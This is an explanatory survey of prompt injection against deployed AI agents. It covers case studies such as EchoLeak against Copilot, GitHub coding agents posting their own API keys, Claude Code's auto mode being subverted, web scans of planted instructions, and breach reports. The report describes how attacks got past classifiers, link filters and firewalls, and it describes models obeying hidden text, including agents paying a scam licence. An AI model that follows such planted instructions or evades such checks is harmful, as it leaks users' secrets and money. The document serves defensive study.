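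The company would have to choose its payment policy carefully. A sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data. That rule would block the fake toner invoice, but it would also block every genuine invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier. A workable compromise is to take the account number from the company's own records and only the amount from the email.

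ToolFence similarly checks where the values in a tool call come from. In one of its examples, the user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient in a particular bill, and a message from elsewhere substitutes a different account. A check on only the tool and the amount would allow the payment, since both are correct. ToolFence blocks it because the account number did not come from the bill.

The toner invoice can still pass if the fraudster is already on the supplier list or can persuade a clerk to change a real supplier's bank details, because every value then comes from the proper place even though it is false. In a test by Li and colleagues, the strictest setting let through five of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Tracking where a value came from cannot reveal that someone deceived the user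 into supplying it.

Accounts departments had checks against false invoices long before language models existed. They match each invoice to a purchase order and a record of delivery, and they telephone a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. Ordinary software can do the matching, and it would reject the toner invoice because nobody ordered toner. A company that skips these checks for small invoices will pay some false ones, whether or not it uses an assistant. Such a loss probably should not count as prompt injection, because the invoice contains no instruction that the assistant should have ignored.

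### Guidance and adoption

Government bodies and industry give similar advice. David C organises his recommendations to match ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard for baseline AI security requirements, and warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published a paper on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites that paper when it cautions that the protocol's access controls protect users only if developers implement them carefully.

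The Frontier Model Forum says some developers offer directories of vetted tools but also let customers add their own, which customers can try in a sandbox before giving them real data. It cites Anthropic's March 2026 reply to NIST's request to companies for information on securing agents. It considers NIST's existing security frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, although NIST did not write them with agents in mind.

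In its June 2026 brief, the Forum recommends that deployers limit an agent's tools and data to what the job strictly requires, enforce those limits outside the model, confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions with a person, and keep audit logs where appropriate. It is more cautious about the lethal trifecta, saying that prohibiting the full combination "may be beneficial" for higher-risk uses but that deployers should weigh this against the loss of usability. The Forum speaks for companies that sell agents, and many of their customers want an assistant with all three abilities.

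The features that developers offer are weak evidence of how many customers switch them on. The strictest designs might spread slowly because of problems like those in the tests of CaMeL, where some tasks were lost and waits were long.

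## Researchers' demonstrations on products in use

Laboratory tests usually use mock-ups, often with the protections around the model switched off. Security researchers also attack finished products with the maker's filters, permissions and network rules in place. They normally report a flaw to the maker privately and publish it once the maker has fixed it or declined to. Many makers pay a reward, known as a bug bounty, for such reports.

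In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of findings on different AI products. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that every attack in the series began by exposing a language model to untrusted content. In one, a programmer could give Google's coding agent, Jules, a task that looked harmless but contained instructions in invisible characters. Hostile text does little damage unless the agent also has something worth stealing or misusing, which an ordinary security weakness often provides.

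### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. It searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, and these passages can include an email from a stranger. In 2025 Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that one such email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker, and named the attack EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context without relying on specific user behaviour, so the researchers called it "zero-click".

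Microsoft had defences against this, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the email got past a classifier trained to detect injections, and the attack then got around the software that removes suspicious links from Copilot's answers. The second defence failed because of an ordinary weakness, an open route for sending data out that a software rule should have closed. Willison (2025) had already seen about a dozen products leak private data in the same way, inside a web address. If Microsoft had closed that route, the email might still have made Copilot give a wrong answer, but it could not have sent the company's data to a stranger this way.

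In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers argue that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection with privileged data. Copilot followed strict permission rules, but these concerned what the employee could read. The employee was entitled to see the files but the email's author was not, so Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's access on the author's behalf.

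Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finalised a fix in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft's official description is a single sentence about "AI command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Microsoft improved the classifier, blocked the route by which data left, or did both.

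### Coding agents that read GitHub

On GitHub, anyone can report a bug in a public project or propose a change to its code. Some projects run AI agents that respond to these contributions automatically. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he calls "Comment and Control", which targets such agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists three affected products: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent.

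The attacker only has to write on the project's GitHub page. In the example from OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan put an instruction in the title of a proposed change, and Anthropic's agent posted its own API key as a comment. A program uses an API key to identify itself to an online service, so a thief could use the service in the owner's name. Guan also reports, in an account reposted by ThreatCluster, that Google's agent published its key in a public bug report. The attacker did not need a server to receive the stolen data, because GitHub displayed it to everyone.

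The agents followed a stranger's instruction, an instance of prompt injection. They could leak a key only because they had access to it while handling strangers' text and could post publicly. A code reviewer has to post comments. The surrounding software needs the key to call the model, but the model has no reason to read it.

GitHub had anticipated part of this problem and given its agent three protections outside the model: a filter that removed credentials from the agent's environment, a scanner for secrets, and a firewall that restricted network connections. Guan got past all three. Deterministic controls like these protect only the routes that their designers thought to cover. For example, a firewall must let a coding agent publish its work on GitHub, so it cannot by itself stop the agent from publishing a secret there.

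OODA Loop points out that GitHub by default withholds secrets from automated jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project. Keeping that setting makes a project safer from the attack on Anthropic's agent, but it would not help with Google's agent in Guan's example, where the hostile text arrived in a bug report.

In *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, OffSeq rates the overall impact as medium and reports no known criminal use of the attack. At publication, it had not confirmed whether the tools' makers had released fixes.

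### Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four disclosures within about ten days in July 2026. In Constantin's view, the agents' mistakes were exploitable in all four cases because people had given the agents access to their accounts and the power to act. Adversa AI lists the subjects of the disclosures as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned agent memory (planted text that an agent stores and acts on in later sessions), and browser extensions.

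Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages. Manifold Security found that any other extension able to run on Anthropic's website could make Claude start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The extension starts these tasks when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether a person or a program had clicked it.

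An earlier version had a worse flaw: a web page could supply the wording of the request. Anthropic responded with a fixed list of tasks, which The Hacker News (2026) calls a real improvement. This removed the prompt injection but left an ordinary weakness, a missing check on who had made a request. Training the model to resist injections would not help with this weakness, because the attacker's words no longer reach the model, but a programmer can add the missing check.

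According to OffSeq, the attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension, and the attacker can choose only among the nine tasks. Many malicious extensions could read the user's Gmail page directly, so the flaw matters most when an extension has access to Anthropic's site but not to the user's mail. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then reads the data without any visible prompt.

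Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that Manifold reported the problem on 21 May and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, but the version current on 7 July still had the flaw. Anthropic said it was tracking the report as part of a broader issue.

In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a more serious attack from the same starting point. The Claude Dispatch feature let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. An extension that could control Anthropic's website could use Dispatch to run code on any computer signed in to the same account. If an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension in their browser at home could reach the employer's source code.

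The extension sent its instructions through the user's account. Even a model that ranked its sources of instructions perfectly would have followed them, because they appeared to come from the user. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, which closes this route. Weizman argues that the underlying design remains in other Claude features that let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. His employer, Forever Security, sells security products and so has an interest in that conclusion, but others can check his description of the design.

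### A web page that Claude Code tried to summarise

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve its commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that people were reviewing badly. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had seen 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

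Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test injections. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. It had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to the models or the classifier under test.

Less than two weeks after the change, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack he had built for auto mode itself. When he asked Claude Code, running on Opus 5, to summarise a web page, the task ended with his own program running on the computer. The page offered encoded records and a program to decode them. Claude refused to run the supplied decoder and wrote its own. But it ran its decoder in the folder of downloaded files, where Python loaded one of Rehberger's files in place of a standard component.

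Rehberger's program opened the calculator to show, without doing harm, that an attacker could run anything. Another version started a second Claude session with its own tools. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to run a command that would have stopped the program, but auto mode blocked the command.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* reports that Rehberger tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%, which means ten or eleven successes in 15 runs. Five runs per variant are too few to estimate the rates precisely. A measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 30%, though even that would be far from zero.

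Rehberger's result is consistent with the one from Trajectory Labs. A test of 72 scenarios can easily miss a rare weakness. If 2% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would contain no vulnerable ones nearly a quarter of the time. Rehberger also kept looking for a weakness in the product until he found one, as a determined attacker would. Laboratory tests of other defences show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

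Security specialists disagree about whether this was prompt injection. Rehberger says it was. Willison (2026) first discussed it as prompt injection too, but then agreed with a reader that it was not a classic case, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He now prefers "confused environment attack". Rehberger explains that his page made the harmful path look like the best way to finish the task, without telling Claude what to do. Under a broad definition, this counts as prompt injection because a stranger's text led the agent to do something its user had not asked for. The attack's final step used a quirk of Python that programmers have known about for decades.

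Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase of its reply, auto mode exists for convenience, and its classifier catches what it can but is "not a security guarantee". In its August announcement, Anthropic had also said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

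Going back to manual approval would probably not have stopped Rehberger. Each of Claude's steps looked reasonable, and the paid testers had missed most of the obviously dangerous commands. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside.

### Why some flaws leave no public record

Security professionals track software flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. A record usually names the affected product and versions, so anyone running the product can tell whether to update. Many records also include a severity score out of 10. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3.

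The catalogue suits software that customers install, but Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft fixed the flaw for everyone at once. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record therefore gives the affected version only as a dash. Customers could not use the record to decide whether to update, but they could learn from it that the flaw had existed and decide whether to investigate past activity.

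The makers gave the GitHub findings less publicity. Kelly, relaying a report in The Register, writes that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan bounties ($1,337 from Google) but assigned no CVE numbers and published no advisories. The companies also did not warn people using older versions. A CVE or advisory would have been useful to those people, because a project still running an old release of an agent does not get the protections in a new one.

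Nobody has to publish an advisory for behaviour that the maker does not regard as a flaw, and Anthropic did not regard Rehberger's finding as one. Makers may also see little point in an advisory when they have no complete fix. An advisory for an ordinary bug tells users to install the version that removes it, but no update makes a model immune to injection. A maker can announce that it has blocked one route, but another message may work the next day. Whether an agent is exposed can also depend on the customer's settings, which lets the maker treat the problem as a matter for its documentation.

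Counts of CVE records are therefore a poor way to compare prompt injection with ordinary weaknesses. A successful injection may lead to a bounty payment and a blog post but no CVE record, whereas an unpatched flaw in a web server fits the catalogue well and usually gets one. A record can also leave out part of the cause. EchoLeak's mentions the injection but not the failure to remove the link that carried the data out.

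### From a working attack to a victim

A demonstration proves that an attack worked on a particular product with particular settings. It can also refute a claim about a defence. Guan, for example, needed only one success to show that GitHub's three extra protections could fail. A demonstration cannot prove that criminals use the same method, and none of the attacks described here has a publicly known victim.

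That absence is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Microsoft was in the best position to look for EchoLeak attacks, because Copilot runs on its servers, but it also had a commercial reason to hope there were none. At least three months passed between Aim's report and Microsoft's finished fix, and an attacker who found the flaw independently could have used it in that time. A key that an agent posts in a public bug report is easier for outsiders to notice. After an attack like Rehberger's, an investigator might find a malicious program on the computer without learning that an AI agent had let it in.

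Demonstrations also cannot show how common such flaws are. Researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom mention products they failed to break. They choose well-known products, and those who specialise in AI agents look for weaknesses involving agents, while a criminal who wants a company's data has no preference for either.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that anyone has used such a tool successfully.

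## Scans of the web and of live traffic

Researchers have searched copies of the public web for text addressed to AI systems, and security companies have published what their products detect. Both kinds of evidence help estimate how often agents encounter hostile instructions outside the laboratory. Planted instructions are rare on the web as a whole. Most were written by pranksters or by site owners who want to keep AI systems away, and very few are attempts to steal anything.

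### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. The researchers collected phrases from earlier studies and public reports, then swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963. They found 27,860 matches.

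Many of the matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Two reviewers checked all the matches except those in the headers that servers send with a page, which the team accepted automatically. This left 12,075 confirmed injections, fewer than half of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The team also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to. Their results brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Because the team retrieved only matching pages from Censys and Shodan, only the Common Crawl figures can show how common injections are.

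In that sample, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every four months. If it followed 0.1% of the injections it encountered, it would follow one about every 340 years, but 100,000 such agents would together follow nearly one a day. However, agents do not pick pages at random. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites but more common on job listings and shopping sites, including some of the more popular ones. An attacker can also raise a page's search ranking for a topic that agents are likely to research.

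The true number is higher, because a keyword search misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, in other languages or inside images. It would probably miss the kind of email that OpenAI describes, which reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections contained an instruction to drop the model's current task, but they had searched for phrases that give that instruction. A website can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send a harmless page to the archive's crawler.

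Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections in this collection. A filter for those templates would catch most of these injections, but an attacker could avoid it by rewording an instruction.

### Who plants instructions, and why

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for other people, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and other posts. In the Gray Swan competition's scenario, by contrast, an outsider plants the text in a product review or a code comment. A site owner can add one line to every page, so page counts exaggerate the number of people involved. For example, 1,463 pages containing a request for AI systems to tell a story came from two hosts.

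About 70% of the confirmed injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the code. Site owners hid others with methods such as white text on a white background, so about 87% were invisible to human visitors. More than half of the injections were in headers, which an AI agent never receives if its harness passes on only the page's text.

Most headers addressed to AI agents are not attacks. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a scan of 217 million web responses by Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites sending such headers, but only 30 injection attempts. The company also checked 113,457 sites that publish an llms.txt file, which gives guidance to language models, and found two attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 injections in headers set by site operators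 in their much larger Common Crawl sample. Their counting method may explain part of the difference, since a site that sends the same header with every page can add thousands to their total.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the categories overlap.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
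| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Disruption usually means asking for random numbers, endless repetition or other nonsense. The researchers class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but many site owners seem to do both. The host counts for the two categories add up to 3,659, but the study found only 2,042 hosts in total, so at least 1,617 must have had both. Owners who object to AI companies collecting their content may see feeding those companies nonsense as a way to protect it.

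To detect AI visitors, a site owner might add an instruction for any AI system to include a particular word in its reply, which would expose an automated job application or forum post. Another use is in hiring, where 48 injections on 23 hosts were meant to make hiring software favour a candidate. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Google found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, including one that lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners tried to help readers by asking AI assistants to add context to their summaries. Google saw few attempts at data theft and no significant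 use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Several sites contained commands to delete a user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. It attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

Legitimate businesses have a more lasting reason to plant instructions, which is to influence what AI assistants recommend. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft found 50 cases of 31 companies hiding instructions in links that offered an AI summary. One click stored an instruction in the user's AI assistant to treat the company as a trusted source. A customer who bought a worse product as a result would be unlikely to notice, and the purchase would not appear in any breach report.

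### Whether the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues also chose 100 distinct instructions at random from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each. Every model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 trials. The forms included a snapshot, which is a structured description of the page as a browser displays it, and a raw response, which includes the headers as well as the page's code.

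| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable summary because of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

When given plain text, small models followed the instruction 8% of the time, and the other groups of models averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. The researchers think the other forms lowered the rate because they preserve signs that the text was hidden. Many pages were too long for some models in HTML or raw form, so the low rates for those forms are partly due to models producing nothing useful. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, because they caused few errors and still kept the rate to 1.1%.

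In six trials, a model warned that the page contained an injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A filter that detected such warnings would also have to block the output. The models had no tools, so the worst result in any trial was a bad summary.

Some attackers plant instructions to make money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a fake page of software documentation. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that programmers' agents would find it. Human visitors saw the same offer, so the page was also an ordinary scam.

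Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. These were two of Meta's Llama models and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A spending limit or a request for approval could have stopped these payments even if the models still fell for the trick.

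Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented it as the real one. None of the 26 models trusted the fake when the researchers also supplied the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it was the only page supplied.

Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", but the payments and misjudgements behind this claim all took place in its own tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, though in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that these payments came from earlier attacks. According to OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, the attack caused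 agents to make unauthorised payments and users to lose money. Zscaler's report does not identify any such user, so a count of incidents based on the database could include an unconfirmed loss.

### Trends and vendors' detections

Google repeated its scan on several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not report the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also a short period from which to project a trend, although Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

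Planted text often stays in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the Common Crawl pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This figure does not measure growth, because the sample leaves out pages that had removed their injections by October 2025.

Check Point, another security company, monitors the prompts that reach AI systems. Between March and May 2026, its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. Long prompts are more likely to include web pages, documents and tool outputs, so Check Point Research infers that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat.

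That explanation is plausible, but a prompt's length does not show who wrote the suspicious part. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce about the same figure even if there were no attacks. Its false alarms could also increase as agents read more outside material, even if attackers did nothing new.

Check Point Research found that extracting the system prompt was the most common aim of the attacks it reviewed in late 2025. Only nine of the 15,387 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection had that aim. The attacks people send to AI applications may therefore differ considerably from the injections site owners leave on web pages.

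In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a breakdown of the injections in its data. The largest group, 28.6%, tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% tried to destroy data. Unit 42 rates the destructive injections as critical, but its ratings are based on how much harm an instruction would do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plain view, compared with fewer than 2% in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two samples differ so much that neither set of percentages can safely be generalized to the whole web.

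In one clearly criminal case reported by Unit 42, a scam product page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system to approve it as an advertisement. The scammer wanted to get past an automated check to reach human victims, so the injection would have been one step in an ordinary fraud. Unit 42 did not confirm that any attempt worked.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live cases that the security company Forcepoint found, and concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Some of the cases look less serious. One asks for a poem about corn, and another asks AI systems to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". Sewani treats a third as an attempt to steal an API key, but it mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

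The companies' lists overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list a page requesting a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes. Check Point Research cites Forcepoint's ten cases and Khodayari and colleagues' count to argue that these attacks have become routine, but Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat". The security companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to prefer the more alarming interpretation.

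### Email, documents and criminal tools

Common Crawl leaves out private email, company files, calendars and most social media. An attacker who wants a particular company's data has more reason to use those channels than to leave text on a public page. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, needed only one email. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that text hidden by making it white on a white background, once used to influence search engines, has also turned up in a US court filing.

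Criminals on closed forums already advertise tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026). Prices start at about $150 a month. An invitation can reach a calendar before its recipient accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the calendar may then read the hidden text. Criminals also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, which would appear on pages whose owners had no part in the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, an August article on the same tools, relies on Proofpoint's research, so it is not independent evidence.

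Proofpoint, which also sells security products, describes the methods as experimental and does not claim that the tools work well. One tool puts its instruction in a part of the PDF file that an AI agent might never process. Proofpoint has not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale.

Proofpoint attributes the scarcity of serious injections to criminals having little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. If that is right, the scarcity reflects how easy the older methods are more than how well agents resist attack. Proofpoint expects more criminals to try injection as organisations adopt more AI applications that are worth attacking.

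## Breach reports: how attackers got in

Breach reports describe attacks that reached real victims, so they are the most direct evidence of which weaknesses criminals use. Five well-documented cases between August 2025 and October 2026 involved an AI agent or a service built around one. In one case, the attacker needed prompt injection to get in. In three others, injection played no part. In the fifth and largest, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the public record does not rule out injection at one step.

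Most breaches take several steps, and an attack usually fails if any necessary step fails. One way to judge injection's role in a breach is to ask whether the attack would have stopped if every model involved had ignored instructions from strangers. The same question can be asked of ordinary controls, and the answer can be yes for both. The last column of the table gives a judgement about which control would most likely have stopped the attack.

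| Case | First entry | Weakness that turned entry into loss | Part played by prompt injection | Control that would have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | The maker's GitHub account | Lasting tokens that opened customers' records | None | Accepting tokens only from approved network addresses |
| Nx, August 2025 | A stranger's text that a build job ran as a command | A job token with power to start a release | None | A read-only token for jobs that handle strangers' text |
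| Moltbook, early 2026 | A database open to the internet | No rules on who could read or change records | None | Access rules on the database |
| Cline, February 2026 | An instruction in a public bug report | Files shared between jobs, and a token left valid | Necessary first step | No command-running tool for the agent that read the reports |
| Binance, October 2026 | Malware in a fake coding test | A deployment token on an engineer's computer | Unknown, at most one link | Running outside code only on a disposable machine |

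### The tokens behind a chat agent

Drift, from the sales software maker Salesloft, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To record the conversations, Drift needs access to the business's account with Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. The business approves the connection once, and Drift receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets it use Salesforce on the business's behalf.

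An attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers' accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The attacker also used Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz, a cloud-security company.

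The attacker got the tokens without having to deceive the chat agent. Salesloft later said that the attacker had been inside its GitHub account between March and June, and had moved from there to the cloud systems that held the tokens. It did not say publicly how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce trusts the tokens the attackers stole, so whoever holds one can keep getting in without a password or a second check, such as a code from a phone. The data taken from Salesforce included passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake, any of which could open another system. Drift's customers were therefore advised to replace the credentials of every application they had connected to it, not only those for Salesforce.

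Okta's experience is good evidence for restricting which network addresses can connect to an account. The identity company reported that the attacker tried a Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. The attacker and the token were no different from those in the successful breaches, so the restriction made the difference.

An attacker could have done the same thing to the maker of a calendar or mailing-list tool, so the Drift breach is weak evidence about the dangers of language models. But it illustrates a risk in the business of selling agents. An agent becomes more useful as customers connect it to more systems, so its maker ends up storing credentials for many customers' systems in one place.

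### A poisoned package that used its victims' AI tools

In August 2025 attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and manage large software projects, with more than 4 million downloads a week. Like many projects, Nx runs automatic jobs on GitHub when an outsider proposes a change to its code. Nx traced the attack to a conventional injection flaw in one of these jobs. The job put the proposal's title into a command without a language model reading it, so an attacker could write a title that would run as part of the command.

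The developers had added the flawed job on 21 August. SecurityWeek reports that they removed it from the main version of the code almost as soon as they learned it was exploitable, but that it remained in an outdated branch, and the attacker proposed a change to that branch. The job ran with a token that gave read and write access to the project. The attacker used the token to start the project's release job and steal that job's credential for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages.

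The attacker then published eight poisoned versions. Installing one started a script that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and posted them in public GitHub repositories. BeyondMachines reports that Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. Two days after the first attack, someone began using the leaked GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public.

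The script also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and used them to search for secrets. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, calls this the first known case of malware using developers' own AI tools in this way.

The script's request was a prompt injection only on a broad definition, because the model did not mistake a document for an instruction. The script was already running with the programmer's permissions and started the AI tool just as the programmer would have, so the request seemed to come from the user, as in the attack through Claude Dispatch. The model might still have refused because of the request's content, but the script could search folders without a model, so a refusal would have limited the damage without preventing the theft.

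Attackers hardly needed AI to reach programmers through npm. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) describes three attacks, including the one on Nx, that together compromised more than 500 packages.

### An open database at Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. The site's public code contained a database key, which is normal for the hosting service it used, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what visitors can do with it. The exposed records included about 1.5 million agent access tokens, roughly 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

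Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote the site's code. That may have contributed to the database being left open, although human programmers have made the same mistake for decades. No theft of the data is publicly known, so Moltbook is better counted as an exposure than as a theft.

This ordinary security weakness could have led to prompt injection on a very large scale. Anyone able to change the database could have rewritten posts that thousands of agents were about to read, and some of those agents had access to their owners' email and files.

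### Cline, where injection came first

Cline is a coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on the project's GitHub page. The second agent could run commands, and Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that an attacker could take control of it by putting an instruction in the title of a report.

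The sorting agent didn't have credentials for publishing Cline, but the jobs that prepared new releases did. Those jobs shared a store of temporary files with the agent's job, so an attacker who controlled the agent could leave files there for a release job to pick up.

Khan published his findings on 9 February 2026. He says Cline had not responded to his private report for several weeks. Cline's developers then quickly removed the agent and began replacing their credentials, but they left an exposed npm token valid. On 17 February somebody used the token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. This version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it on Cline to obtain the credentials.

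The Cline attack is the strongest counterexample to the claim that ordinary weaknesses cause most of the harm. The attacker had no account at Cline and no stolen password. If the sorting agent had ignored the instruction in the bug report, the attacker could not have reached the token this way.

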